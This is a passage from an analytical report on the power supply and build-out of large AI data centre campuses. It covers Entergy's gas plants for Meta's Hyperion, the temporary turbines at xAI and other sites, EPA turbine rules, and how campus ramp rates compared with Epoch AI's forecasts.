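It is also unclear whether the 5 GW figure refers to IT power. If it does, the campus will need 6 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, or 7 GW at 1.4. The ten plants would have a combined capacity of 7,540 MW, enough for either. But IEEFA's *Entergy's data center-driven natural gas buildout will cost Louisiana residents* (2026) puts the campus's expected demand at about four times the peak demand of New Orleans, and Arbaje equates the ten plants' capacity to six times that peak. These rough comparisons imply that the campus would need about two-thirds of the plants' capacity, or about 5 GW, as facility power. Its IT power would then be about 4.2 GW at a PUE of 1.2.

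In its filings, Entergy calls the original campus Project Laidley and the expansion Project Evest. For Evest, Entergy wants to build four plants near the campus and three at its Big Cajun site in Pointe Coupee Parish. The plan also includes three battery projects and more than 250 miles of high-voltage lines.

The commission is due to vote on 16 December 2026. Even if construction began the next day, a 40-month schedule would end in April 2030. In *Direct Testimony of Edward Burgess* (2026), an expert for opponents of the plan warned that the timeline carries "significant execution risk" and proposed other ways to supply the expansion between 2027 and 2033.

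### Who pays for the plants

Entergy and Meta say that Meta covers the full cost of the infrastructure it needs for the length of its contract. They also say other customers will save more than $2 billion, up from $650 million under the first agreement, because Meta will pay part of the fixed costs of Entergy's existing system.

Critics mainly worry about what happens when the contract ends. The first three plants should last 30 years, but Meta originally committed to 15, with three optional five-year extensions. After 15 years, its payments would have covered only 48% of the initial investment, according to Kunkel, who warned that other customers could face hundreds of millions of dollars in extra costs, or even billions. The July 2026 announcement mentions a 20-year term, which is still 10 years shorter than the plants' expected life.

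Entergy responded that it would need four other gas plants between 2041 and 2044 anyway, and that if Meta left, the existing plants could take their place and save customers the cost of building them. Kunkel objected that these future plants do not appear in Entergy's 2023 long-term plan, and that slower growth in demand could make some of them unnecessary. Meta also needs to give only 12 months' notice before leaving, so Entergy could already have spent heavily on the four plants by the time it found out.

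This part of Entergy's case depends on a forecast of demand more than 15 years ahead. Glick found that the estimated savings almost disappear if Meta pays only its minimum bill during the first term.

Other customers pay some of the costs even while Meta stays. All customers share the $546 million cost of the Mount Olive line, which Entergy says will make the whole network more reliable. They also share fuel costs, so higher gas prices would raise everyone's bills.

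The plants are becoming more expensive. Entergy originally estimated $3.2 billion for the first three, or about $1.4 billion per gigawatt. S&P Global puts the next seven at $12.9 billion, or about $2.5 billion per gigawatt. At least one of the approved plants is already over its original budget, according to *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval* (Hawkins, 2026). Higher costs increase the amount that other customers could have to pay if Meta leaves.

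Entergy initially estimated that buying the Cottonwood plant would add $7.27 to a typical household's monthly bill in the first year. Entergy Louisiana's president, Phillip May, said that "no single customer" was driving the purchase and pointed to demand from gas export terminals, steel and petrochemicals. Sisung agreed that Entergy would eventually need more power, but said the near-term need came mainly from Meta.

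Under a settlement filed on 4 December, Meta's subsidiaries would pay $331 million to reduce costs for other customers: $238 million towards another Entergy plant, Westlake, and $93 million to cover higher equipment costs for the expansion. The first-year increase would fall to $3.60 a month. Sisung expects it to drop to 84 cents once Westlake opens, which Entergy projects for October 2030. The settlement addresses much of the objection, but households would still pay more at first for a purchase that Meta's demand has brought forward.

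Entergy wants the commission to approve the Cottonwood purchase on 16 December as well. Three groups have asked a Baton Rouge court to block the fast-track process behind the vote on the seven plants. They say the commission adopted that process without telling the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

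## The stopgap power compared

Four of the eight campuses installed their own gas generators because their grid connections were missing, late or too small. The generator capacities below exclude batteries.

| Campus | Main supply | Stopgap equipment | Capacity (MW) | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | Grid | Trailer-mounted gas turbines, batteries | About 421 at peak | Mostly removed; 12 turbines (198 MW) stayed |
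| Colossus 2 | Gas turbines in Southaven | Trailer-mounted gas turbines, batteries | About 1,775 in July 2026 | Still the main supply; 41 permanent turbines permitted |
| Stargate Abilene | Grid | Ten gas turbines | 360 | Kept as backup |
| Prometheus | Grid for the halls, gas for the tents | Two plants with turbines, engines and batteries | 400 | Ten-year contract |
| New Carlisle | Grid | None found | 0 | – |
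| Fairwater Atlanta | Grid | None found | 0 | – |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Grid | None found | 0 | – |
| Hyperion | Grid, with new utility gas plants | None announced | 0 | Not yet running |

The date of the power request explains much of the difference. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) states that large data centres opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before requests surged. New Carlisle fits this pattern, with a 2023 request, but xAI did not begin looking for power in Memphis until 2024.

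### Turbines, engines, fuel cells and batteries

A gas turbine burns gas in compressed air and sends the hot exhaust through blades that turn a generator. Industrial turbines are designed for use on the ground, while aeroderivative turbines are adapted jet engines. An aeroderivative reaches full output in five to ten minutes and an industrial turbine in about 20, so aeroderivatives make better backup.

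Either type can come on a trailer. Trailer-mounted turbines are quick to deploy mainly because rental companies already own them. TechRepublic's *Power Is the New Gold Rush for AI Data Centers* says mobile units can reach a site within months, and describes four that supply one AI company with 100 MW in total.

Gas engines work like car engines and lose less efficiency than turbines at part load. They are small, so a large campus needs hundreds of them. Fuel cells convert gas to electricity without burning it and emit very little nitrogen oxide. Their main maker, Bloom Energy, planned to supply Oracle's data centres within 90 days, according to TechTarget. But in late 2025 the largest working fuel-cell plants had capacities of only tens of megawatts.

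Combined-cycle plants, like those Entergy is building for Hyperion, burn the least gas but take years to get.

Most prices and delivery times in the table come from Pandey and colleagues. The combined-cycle and battery prices are from S&P Global (2026), in 2028 dollars.

| Equipment | Unit size (MW) | Efficiency | Delivery | Cost per kW | Fuel and capital per MWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented trailer turbines | 16–35 | 33–40% | Weeks to months, if available | Rental | No public price |
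| Industrial turbines | 5–50 | 33–40% | 12–36 months | $1,500–1,800 | $75–91 |
| Aeroderivative turbines | 30–60 | 33–40% | 18–36 months | $1,700–2,000 | $81–96 |
| Gas engines | 3–20 | 42–45% (assumed) | 15–24 months | $1,700–2,000 | $69–78 |
| Fuel cells | 0.3 | 49–57% | About 3 months (Bloom's plan for Oracle) | $3,000–4,000 | $92–118 |
| Combined-cycle plant | 400 or more | About 60% | After 2030, plus about 2 years to build | $2,293 | $68 |
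| Ten-hour battery | About 2 per container | Returns about 80% | No figure | $2,103 | Generates no power |
| Grid power | – | – | Often several years | Varies | $65 (assumed price) |

The last column is a rough calculation that assumes gas at $4 per million British thermal units (Btu), a yearly capital charge of 12%, and an average draw of 70% of capacity. It allows 40% spare capacity for turbines, 15% for engines and fuel cells, and none for a combined-cycle plant. It excludes maintenance, which is especially expensive for fuel cells because their stacks last only five or six years. Each $1 increase in the gas price adds about $9 per megawatt-hour for a turbine and $6 for a combined-cycle plant.

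Delivery times are uncertain too. In October 2025, Rives and Bennett reported 12 to 18 months for new aeroderivative turbines, well below the range Pandey and colleagues gave two months later.

Solar panels with batteries would need neither gas nor an air permit, but in S&P Global's example, a 627 MW data centre would need 2,705 MW of panels. The panels alone would cost about $3.0 billion, twice as much as a 627 MW combined-cycle plant.

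### Why an on-site plant needs spare units

The US grid delivers power about 99.93% of the time, according to Pandey and colleagues, or all but about six hours a year. It can do this because when one power plant fails, others can replace its output. An off-grid campus has to provide its own spares. Engineers call a plant with one spare unit "N+1". An "N+1+1" plant has a second spare, so it can still meet demand if one unit fails while another is out for maintenance.

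Six 35 MW turbines, the size of the larger machines at Abilene, can supply 210 MW, just enough for a campus that needs 200 MW of facility power. An N+1+1 plant for that campus would therefore have eight turbines, or 280 MW. Normally seven would run at 82% of their capacity. If one failed, the other six would go up to 95%.

The next table assumes that each turbine is available 95% of the time and that the turbines fail independently.

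| Turbines | Total capacity (MW) | Time with at least six available | Hours short per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 210 | 73.5% | 2,321 |
| 7 | 245 | 95.6% | 389 |
| 8 | 280 | 99.4% | 51 |
| 9 | 315 | 99.94% | 6 |

On these assumptions, matching the grid takes three spare turbines, which would cost about $160 million to $190 million. Hot weather lowers a turbine's output, and if each could deliver only 31 MW, the campus would need seven running instead of six. Spares would not help if the gas supply failed.

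A training campus can manage with fewer turbines. Five would still give it 175 MW, enough to keep most of the chips working. Pandey and colleagues say this is why xAI and Crusoe could avoid overbuilding their plants.

Smaller generators also reduce the need for spares, because each failure removes less power. An off-grid campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas, uses hundreds of engines of about 4 MW each, and spares add only 10% to 17%.

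### Why the load swings

Chips that train a model together calculate and pause at the same time, so the whole cluster's power demand rises and falls sharply. At Colossus 1, it swings by 10 to 20 MW several times a second.

A generator's speed sets the frequency of its electricity, which is 60 cycles a second in the United States. When demand jumps, the generator slows until the turbine burns more fuel, and the frequency drops. On the public grid, many heavy spinning generators share the added load. An isolated plant has only its own generators, and a large enough drop in frequency can trip its breakers.

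The swings can also damage the machines by twisting the shaft between turbine and generator back and forth, which can shorten its life, as Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros explain in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (2026). They can increase pollution too, because low-emission burners work properly only above roughly half of a turbine's rated output. Below that, emissions of nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide rise sharply.

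Batteries respond much faster than a turbine's fuel supply, so they can absorb the swings while the turbines run close to the average load. This takes very little energy. A 15 MW swing that lasts a tenth of a second involves about 0.4 kilowatt-hours, and one Tesla Megapack stores about 3,900. The number of batteries needed depends on how much power each can deliver at once. A Megapack can deliver about 2 MW, so eight could cover the swing.

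Replacing a failed turbine's output takes more batteries. A standby industrial turbine needs about 20 minutes to reach full output, and covering 35 MW for that long uses 11.7 megawatt-hours. Three Megapacks could store that much energy, but delivering 35 MW takes 18. The power developer Liberty Energy told investors in July 2026 that battery power across its data centre clients averages half of the gas capacity.

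During a short circuit, turbines and engines can briefly supply five to ten times their normal current, which trips the breakers and disconnects the fault. Batteries and fuel cells supply at most about twice their normal current, so a campus that relies on them alone may need extra spinning machines.

### What six months are worth

A hypothetical campus with 100 MW of IT power and a PUE of 1.4 needs 140 MW of facility power at full load. It draws 98 MW on average, or about 858,000 megawatt-hours a year. To have 40% spare capacity, it needs 196 MW of industrial turbines, which cost about $323 million at $1,650 per kilowatt.

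Under the equipment table's assumptions, on-site gas power costs $45 per megawatt-hour in capital and $38 in fuel. Maintenance adds $10, for a total of $93, compared with an assumed $65 for grid power. The campus would therefore pay about $24 million more a year for on-site gas.

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that the plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT power, or $500 million for this campus. That cost would raise the yearly premium to about $45 million.

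Pandey and colleagues estimate that AI cloud companies earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. Starting 100 MW six months early would bring in $500 million to $600 million, at least ten times the higher yearly premium. Rents may have risen since. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month. By Measured AI's count, that covers about 325,000 chips, which would need roughly 550 MW at Epoch's ratios. At that price, six months of 100 MW would be worth about $1.4 billion.

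How much of the early revenue is a gain depends on whether the owner has already bought the chips. If so, almost all of it is, because the chips would lose value while sitting idle. An owner who could have ordered the chips six months later gains only the profit from those months, which would be $125 million to $150 million at a 25% margin. That would easily cover the yearly premium, but not the cost of a $323 million plant scrapped after six months. The case for a stopgap therefore depends partly on renting the turbines, reselling them or keeping them as backup.

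Published estimates of the gain can be far too high. Tom's Hardware suggested that xAI could have earned $3 billion to $4 billion at Colossus 1 between July and November 2024, before a 150 MW substation started. At the $10 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt a year that it cites, 150 MW would earn only about $500 million to $600 million in four months. The larger figure is about right for a full gigawatt. (The substation did not start until May 2025, so xAI relied on turbines for longer than the article assumed.)

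Holbrook and colleagues go much further, estimating that a gigawatt used for inference can earn a model developer $100 billion a year, enough to pay for its power plant in 20 days. They assume high prices and enough paying users to keep the chips busy. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells research on the on-site power market.

The calculation also assumes that on-site power saves six months. It did at Colossus 1, where xAI could rent turbines immediately, but at Prometheus, finished tents stood idle because their gas plants were not ready.

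### Turbine backlogs and gas pipelines

The largest turbines have the longest waits. In late 2025 the three main makers, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power, were taking orders for 2028 and 2029. By September 2026 the first open slots were after 2030, according to Holbrook and colleagues. They counted 75 GW of firm orders for on-site generation at AI data centres, about 20 GW of it from the second quarter of 2026. They expected such plants to power only about 3 GW of IT capacity in the United States by the end of the year.

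Gas turbine manufacturers have been slow to expand because they remember earlier busts. GE shipped more than 60 GW of turbines in 2001 but produced less than 10 GW in its lowest year between 2017 and 2022. It now plans 24 GW a year, roughly its level before that slump. Turbine blades also limit production because they need special alloys and very precise machining, and only four Western companies make most of them.

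A market in turbine delivery slots has developed as a result. In one sale, the buyer paid 16% above the fixed price, or 46% with all costs included, to get a turbine sooner. Other developers have turned to new suppliers. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* reports that one ordered $1.25 billion of turbines from Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold power equipment. Many more have switched to gas engines, which utilities rarely compete for. The engine maker INNIO expects to raise its output from 3.5 GW in 2025 to around 10 GW a year by 2030.

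A generator needs enough gas, and a nearby pipeline may have no spare capacity. Pipeline approval is fairly quick in Texas, where Crusoe applied to build its own line at Abilene. Approval has been much harder for Project Jupiter, a Stargate site in New Mexico that needs an interstate pipeline. The line was due in August 2026, but the pipeline company had no approved route by then. The company moved the date to February 2027, which Holbrook and colleagues think is two or three months too early.

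Even Hyperion's utility plants depend on a new pipeline. The 13-mile line to the two plants beside the campus is due in February 2028, 19 months after the company applied to build it.

### The federal rules on temporary turbines

Federal rules exempt some portable engines, classed as "nonroad engines", from air permits, but a federal judge ruled in October 2026 that xAI's trailer-mounted turbines at Southaven were not mobile sources.

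The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) created a separate category for temporary turbines in January 2026. EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines* (2026) allows a turbine to stay for up to 24 months if its maker certifies that it emits no more than 25 parts per million of nitrogen oxides. New permanent turbines that run most of the time have to meet a limit of 15 parts per million if they are medium-sized and 5 if they are large. The temporary category covers turbines that burn up to 850 million Btu an hour, which is about 90 MW of output at 36% efficiency. Every trailer-mounted model at the xAI sites falls under that limit.

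A turbine that stays longer than 24 months loses its temporary status for the whole period. The owner cannot restart the 24 months by replacing it with another temporary turbine. But the rule does not limit how many turbines can run at one site, so a fleet can emit a great deal even if every unit complies.

The category relaxes monitoring and record-keeping. A site may still need an air permit, because federal emission standards and construction permits are separate requirements.

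The same rule could lead to a wider exemption, because portable turbines certified to any nonroad standards EPA later sets for them would no longer count as stationary sources, according to Clark Hill's *EPA’s New Turbine Rules Provide Air Permitting Relief for Data Centers* (2026). Axios' *Trump moves to ease environmental rules for data centers* (2026) reported in September that EPA was considering such a change, citing John Walke of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, but EPA did not confirm it. The change could give future operators the defence that xAI lost in court.

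In May, EPA also proposed letting developers build foundations, utility connections and building shells before they have an air permit, as Greenberg Traurig's *Data Centers and Air Quality* describes. In July, EPA (2026) issued guidance that its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, does not cover power plants with no grid connection.

Environmental groups consider the turbine rule too weak. Clean Air Task Force's *EPA’s final rule falls short of proposed limits on air pollution* (2026) argues that, for most turbines, the rule ignores what modern pollution controls can achieve. EPA estimates the rule will cut nitrogen oxide emissions by at most 296 tons a year nationwide by 2032. The first 27 turbines at Southaven could emit about six times that much.

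In a notice dated 4 December 2026, EPA denied a petition from several of these groups "in nearly all respects", according to Headwaters Wire's *EPA denies one petition, partially denies another on turbine emission standards* (2026). It agreed to reconsider three narrower points, including a permitting exemption for some smaller sources, but the rule stays in force in the meantime. Opponents have 60 days from publication to challenge the decision in court.

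Plant size still matters under the ordinary permit rules because a simple gas plant that could emit more than 250 tons a year of any one pollutant faces a full federal review. The limit is lower in areas with poor air quality. Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a 250 MW plant with good controls could emit about 241 tons of nitrogen oxides a year.

Some developers therefore aim just below a limit. Project Jupiter first asked to cap one of its gas plants at 248.9 tons. New Mexico's regulator considered that too close to the limit to enforce, and the developer later switched to fuel cells. In Texas, the power company VoltaGrid has a permit for 49.97 tons, where the limit is 50. Environmental groups have threatened to sue, alleging that companies divide or limit projects to avoid stricter review.

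### A bridge or a permanent plant?

Colossus 1 is the best example of using stopgap power until grid power arrives. Its turbine capacity fell from about 421 MW to 198 MW as the substations came online, and other sites can rent the removed turbines. At Abilene, the turbines now back up the grid supply. On-site plants can also reduce what other electricity customers pay for new power plants and lines, since the campus pays for its own.

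The other two sites support the critics. xAI has a permit for 1.2 GW of permanent turbines at Southaven and has ordered another 1.9 GW, and Meta's contract for the Socrates plants lasts ten years. The four campuses have installed roughly 2,950 MW of gas generation, counting each at its peak, and have removed only about 220 MW. Most of the equipment is less than two years old, so the share removed could still rise. But some campuses, including the one in Shackelford County, are now designed to run without the grid from the start.

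Using small turbines permanently would be bad for the climate. With turbines that are 36% efficient, the 100 MW campus in the earlier example would emit about 430,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. A combined-cycle plant would emit about 260,000 tonnes to generate the same electricity.

The owner's calculation leaves out the harm to neighbours. Opponents say the Southaven fleet could emit 47 tons of formaldehyde a year on top of its nitrogen oxides, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. That figure is for potential emissions, but even a much smaller amount would harm people living nearby.

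Stopgap power is most likely to be temporary when the grid connection replacing it already has a date. Colossus 1 had one substation under construction and another planned while its turbines were running. Colossus 2 still had no utility supply in May 2026, and xAI has not announced a date for one.

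## The ramp rates compared

xAI's Colossus 2 has added about 75 MW of IT power a month since it first powered up, more than any other large campus. Abilene follows at about 55 MW a month, and Prometheus, New Carlisle and Fairwater Atlanta are all near 40. Colossus 2's lead is probably real, but modest errors in the dates and power figures could change the order of the other four. Growth has been slower than forecast. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected five campuses to pass 1 GW of facility power by July 2026. Only two did, and a third probably followed in the autumn.

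### From land clearing to first power

The dates in the table come from Epoch AI's database, and a month is counted as 30.4 days. The count for Colossus 1 starts at the first visible road work because the site already had a factory on it.

| Campus | Work begins | First power | Days | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1 | 24 April 2024 | 11 August 2024 | 109 | 3.6 |
| Colossus 2 | 28 February 2025 | 19 October 2025 | 233 | 7.7 |
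| Stargate Abilene | 31 May 2024 | 26 September 2025 | 483 | 15.9 |
| New Carlisle | 9 February 2024 | 23 June 2025 | 500 | 16.4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 9 April 2023 | 14 October 2025 | 919 | 30.2 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 14 July 2023 | 16 April 2026 | 1,007 | 33.1 |
| Prometheus | 14 April 2022 | 14 October 2025 | 1,279 | 42.0 |

Hyperion had gone more than 23 months without first power by the end of November 2026.

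The time to first power depends heavily on the choice of start date. Prometheus comes last because Meta cleared the land in 2022 for an ordinary data centre. It switched the project to advanced AI only in early 2025, according to Epoch AI's account in GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Prometheus reached first power less than ten months after that switch. DataCenterNews dates the start of construction at New Carlisle to September 2024, seven months after the land clearing. Counting from that date would cut the time to first power from 16 months to about nine.

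### Growth after first power

The ramp rate leaves out the capacity a campus starts with:

ramp rate = (latest IT power − IT power at first power) ÷ months between the two

The next table applies this to the newest figures. Its last column extends every campus to the same end date, 30 November 2026.

| Campus | At first power (MW) | Latest (MW) | Added (MW) | Months to latest step | MW per month | MW per month to 30 November |
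|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 239 | 1,246 | 1,007 | 13.4 | 75 | 75 |
| Stargate Abilene | 103 | 824 | 721 | 13.2 | 55 | 51 |
| Prometheus | 76 | 676 | 600 | 13.5 | 44 | 44 |
| New Carlisle | 398 | 1,037 | 639 | 15.9 | 40 | 37 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 321 | 636 | 315 | 8.0 | 39 | 23 |
| Colossus 1 | 35 | 340 | 305 | 11.3 | 27 | 11 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | 369 | 369 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

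Colossus 2 added 90 MW a month up to June 2026, but including the newest figure lowers that rate. The table uses 30 November as the arrival date for the latest 300 MW, but the servers may have started well before Epoch AI raised its estimate. If they started in mid-July, when the turbines in Southaven could already supply them, the campus reached 1,246 MW at 114 MW a month.

The rates for Abilene and Prometheus include steps that nobody has confirmed. Without those steps, the rates are 45 and 37 MW a month.

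Because capacity arrives in blocks, a campus's ramp rate can change sharply from one day to the next. According to the dates in Epoch AI's August entry, Colossus 2's rate was zero on 5 April 2026 and 45 MW a month on 6 April. It then fell to 32 by 14 June and jumped to 90 the following day. New Carlisle's rate fell from 57 in March to 32 on 18 October, then rose to 40 when two more buildings were added to the total.

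Leaving out the first block also means that a campus's rate can rise if part of that block starts earlier. Epoch AI counts Buildings 1 and 2 at Fairwater Atlanta as one block. If Building 1 had started alone two months earlier, with half of that block's power, the campus would then have added about 475 MW in ten months. Its rate would be 48 MW a month instead of 39, with the same equipment.

A measure that includes the first block is the time from land clearing to a fixed amount of power. Five campuses have more than 600 MW on Epoch AI's figures, and they passed that level after the following times:

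| Campus | First step above 600 MW | Months from land clearing |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW, 15 June 2026 | 15.5 |
| New Carlisle | 626 MW, 23 December 2025 | 22.4 |
| Stargate Abilene | 618 MW, 10 September 2026 | 27.3 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 636 MW, 14 June 2026 | 38.2 |
| Prometheus | 676 MW, 30 November 2026 (projected) | 55.6 |

Colossus 2 still comes first, but New Carlisle moves ahead of Abilene by almost five months. Abilene has the higher ramp rate partly because it started small.

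### Changing the dates and the power

Epoch AI inferred all four of New Carlisle's dates, so the site is a good test of how much errors in the estimates could change these rates. The table shows the effect of shifting the dates by two months and changing the power by a factor of 1.4, the usual range of error in Epoch AI's power estimates.

| Assumption | Working | MW per month |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's figures | 639 ÷ 15.9 | 40 |
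| First power two months earlier | 639 ÷ 17.9 | 36 |
| First power two months earlier, latest step two months later | 639 ÷ 19.9 | 32 |
| First power two months later, latest step two months earlier | 639 ÷ 11.9 | 54 |
| All power figures 1.4 times lower | 456 ÷ 15.9 | 29 |
| All power figures 1.4 times higher | 895 ÷ 15.9 | 56 |
| Lowest combination | 456 ÷ 19.9 | 23 |
| Highest combination | 895 ÷ 11.9 | 75 |

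The date of first power could realistically be off by two months, since DataCenterNews' account implies a date around April 2025. Raising or lowering all the power figures together is also reasonable here, because most of the buildings are nearly identical. At a campus with several kinds of building, such as Prometheus, the errors could partly cancel out or distort the growth more than the total.

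New Carlisle would match Colossus 2's 75 MW a month only if both dates and the power estimate were off by their full margins of error, all in the direction that understates New Carlisle's rate. Most of the power estimate for Colossus 2 also comes from chip numbers in SpaceX's prospectus, which are better evidence than building sizes. The difference between Abilene's 55 MW a month and New Carlisle's 40 is much less certain, because an error in New Carlisle's power estimate alone could erase it.

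These limits are not the worst case, because some of Epoch AI's power estimates are probably off by more than a factor of 1.4.

### The forecast of November 2025

Epoch AI launched its database on 4 November 2025 with predictions of the month in which each of five campuses would reach 1 GW of facility power. A site reaches 1 GW when its IT power equals 1,000 MW divided by its PUE, the ratio of facility power to IT power. Epoch AI's default PUE is 1.2 for Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, and 1.4 for xAI. For Abilene, its documentation lists 206 MW of IT power and 288 MW of facility power in March 2026, a ratio of 1.4.

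| Campus | PUE | IT power needed (MW) | Forecast | Current estimate | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | 1.2 | 833 | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.4 | 714 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | 1.2 | 833 | March 2026, "borderline" | Not reached (763 MW) | More than 8 |
| Prometheus | 1.2 | 833 | May 2026 | Not reached (811 MW, projected) | More than 6 |
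| Stargate Abilene | 1.4 | 714 | July 2026 | November 2026, inferred | 4 |

The three campuses that reached a gigawatt were 3.3 months late on average. That average understates the delay because it leaves out the two campuses still below a gigawatt. At the end of November, Atlanta was at least eight months late and Prometheus at least six. Including those minimums raises the average to 4.8 months, and it will keep rising. On Epoch AI's current schedule, Prometheus should pass a gigawatt in July 2027, 14 months after the forecast date. With a PUE of 1.4, it would do so in January 2027.

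Using the other default PUE, 1.2, changes the result for only one other campus. Abilene would have 989 MW of facility power with all eight buildings running, so it would never reach a gigawatt.

A delay of a few months is large for forecasts that looked only two to eight months ahead. Epoch AI expected New Carlisle to take another two months, but it took four. Colossus 2 took seven months instead of three, and Abilene took 12 instead of eight. All five misses were in the same direction. If early and late arrivals were equally likely, that would happen by chance about one time in 16. However, the forecasts share a method, so they are not independent.

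Some of the misses reflect changes in Epoch AI's estimates as well as actual delays. Atlanta's Buildings 3 and 4 started in June, three months after the forecast date, but all four buildings together still fall well short of a gigawatt. Epoch AI had expected more power from the campus than it now finds there. At Prometheus, the forecast date was too early because the tents had to wait for gas plants. GlobeSt reported that as late as January 2026, Epoch AI expected more than 1,360 MW there by the end of the year. If that figure was facility power, which the database used at the time, the current projection is only 60% to 70% of it.

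Other forecasts from the same period were more accurate. Epoch AI expected the first phase at Fairwater Wisconsin to start in March 2026, and it started in mid-April. Epoch also expected Colossus 2 to be the most powerful campus of 2026, with computing capacity equal to 1.4 million H100 chips. By late November its estimated capacity was 1.475 million, so the capacity forecast was about right, although the campus reached one gigawatt four months late.

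Later forecasts were not always more accurate. In January 2026, Epoch AI moved its forecast for when Colossus 2 would reach one gigawatt to May, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. That forecast was off by only a month. In its June 2026 dataset, Epoch AI expected the next step at Colossus 2 on 1 July, about two weeks after the date it now gives. But in the same dataset it expected New Carlisle's last two buildings to start on 21 June, and it now gives 19 October, four months later.

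### Are other data centres as late?

Delays of this size are common in the wider industry, though estimates of how common depend on which projects are counted. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (February 2026) cited an estimate by the research company Sightline Climate that as many as half of the world's data centre projects due in 2026 could be late. Sightline found that up to 11 GW of the planned capacity had been announced but showed no sign of construction.

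In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) objected that such counts rely on press releases taken at face value. They argued that most of the missing capacity was never realistic for 2026. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells their forecast for data centres built by the largest cloud companies in North America, and that forecast had moved by only about 1% in six months.

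SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* helps to reconcile the two positions by showing that a forecast of the industry's total can be nearly right even when many of the individual dates are wrong. SynMax, which also sells forecasts based on satellite images, checked a September 2025 list of 168 projects, totalling 11 GW, that were due by the end of June 2026. Only 5.5 GW of that arrived on time, but about 10 GW came online across the market because projects missing from the list made up most of the difference.

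The five campuses in Epoch AI's forecast were all well into construction in November 2025, so their delays can't be explained by companies announcing projects without building them. A better comparison is another SynMax analysis, which found likely delays of more than three months at about 40% of sites due in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*. The companies denied being behind schedule.

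Musk has since forecast that Colossus 2 will roughly double from 1,246 MW within about 30 days, according to Winer's *In ~30 days one single SpaceX data center will have more AI* (2026), published on 6 December. That would raise its ramp rate to about 155 MW a month. In August, Epoch AI projected that the campus would reach only 1,531 MW, in February 2027.

The extra power is supposed to come at least partly from the grid. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) reported that Musk announced a 500-kilovolt connection to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) on 29 November, for almost 1 GW. TVA has not confirmed the amount or a date. Doubling the campus would raise its full load to about 3,490 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.4. The new connection and the turbines counted in July could together supply about 2,775 MW, or 80% of that. This would cover typical average draw but not the peaks,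 so xAI would need to add turbines or limit the load.

### Why some campuses were faster

xAI started quickly in large part because both of its campuses used existing buildings, which had roofs from the first day. Epoch AI normally allows 150 days from a finished roof to first power. Colossus 1 took 109 days, and Colossus 2 took 233 because it had to wait for its turbines.

Abilene took 483 days from bare land. Subtracting the usual 150 days leaves 333, or 11 months, for the groundwork and the shell, which is longer than the eight-month difference between Abilene and Colossus 2. The advantage of starting with an existing building may also have lasted beyond the first cluster, since Cleanview lists another former warehouse, of about 810,000 square feet, among xAI's properties in Southaven.

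A campus's growth rate seems to depend more on having power when the buildings are ready than on where the power comes from. Measured AI attributes xAI's speed above all to its decision to generate its own electricity, and Colossus 2 did need gas turbines, since it had no large grid connection while it grew from 239 to 1,246 MW. But on-site power alone does not make a campus fast. xAI rented existing turbines or took over delivery slots, whereas Meta waited 14 months for its first gas plant in Ohio to be built. New Carlisle, which is on the grid, added 57 MW a month for its first nine months, faster than Prometheus has grown.

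Permits affected the timing too. Mississippi approved xAI's permanent turbines on 11 March 2026. The first temporary turbines reached Southaven 79 days before first power. If xAI had waited for the March permit and then needed another 79 days, the first cluster would have started around 29 May 2026, 15 months after land clearing, which is close to the times at Abilene and New Carlisle. This calculation is rough, because xAI might have applied earlier or asked for fewer turbines if it had needed a permit first. It still suggests that running turbines without a permit saved about as much time as using an existing warehouse.

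The size of the buildings affects when a campus starts and how steadily it grows, but has no clear effect on the ramp rate. Microsoft's Fairwater campuses have the largest buildings among the sites built from bare land, and took about twice as long to start as Abilene and New Carlisle. Meta's tents are the smallest, at 26 MW each, but Prometheus still grew in large steps because groups of six tents shared a power plant. Amazon's campus, with 57 MW buildings, and Crusoe's, with 103 MW buildings, grew fairly similarly. The number of buildings a developer can finish and power at once probably matters more than the size of each.

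Chip supply has the least evidence behind it as a cause of delay. Oracle's deliveries to Abilene rose as the buildings neared completion, which suggests that construction was holding up the chips. At Prometheus, the holdup was electricity. New chips can also cause delays by changing what a building needs. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Core Scientific blamed part of the delay at the campus it was building in Denton, Texas, on changes to the design of Nvidia's GB200 hardware. No similar delay is on record at the seven running campuses.

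Knuhtsen and colleagues also stress experience, since new developers often underestimate how long cooling and electrical work takes after the shell is up. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised its first 50 MW within four months and took 10 or 11. Late deliveries accounted for two months of the delay, and installation and testing for much of the rest. This explanation fits the large campuses poorly. xAI had never built a data centre before Colossus 1 and grew fastest at its second campus, while Meta had been building in New Albany since 2017 and has the longest projected delay against the gigawatt forecast. Experience may help developers keep to a schedule without helping them build faster.

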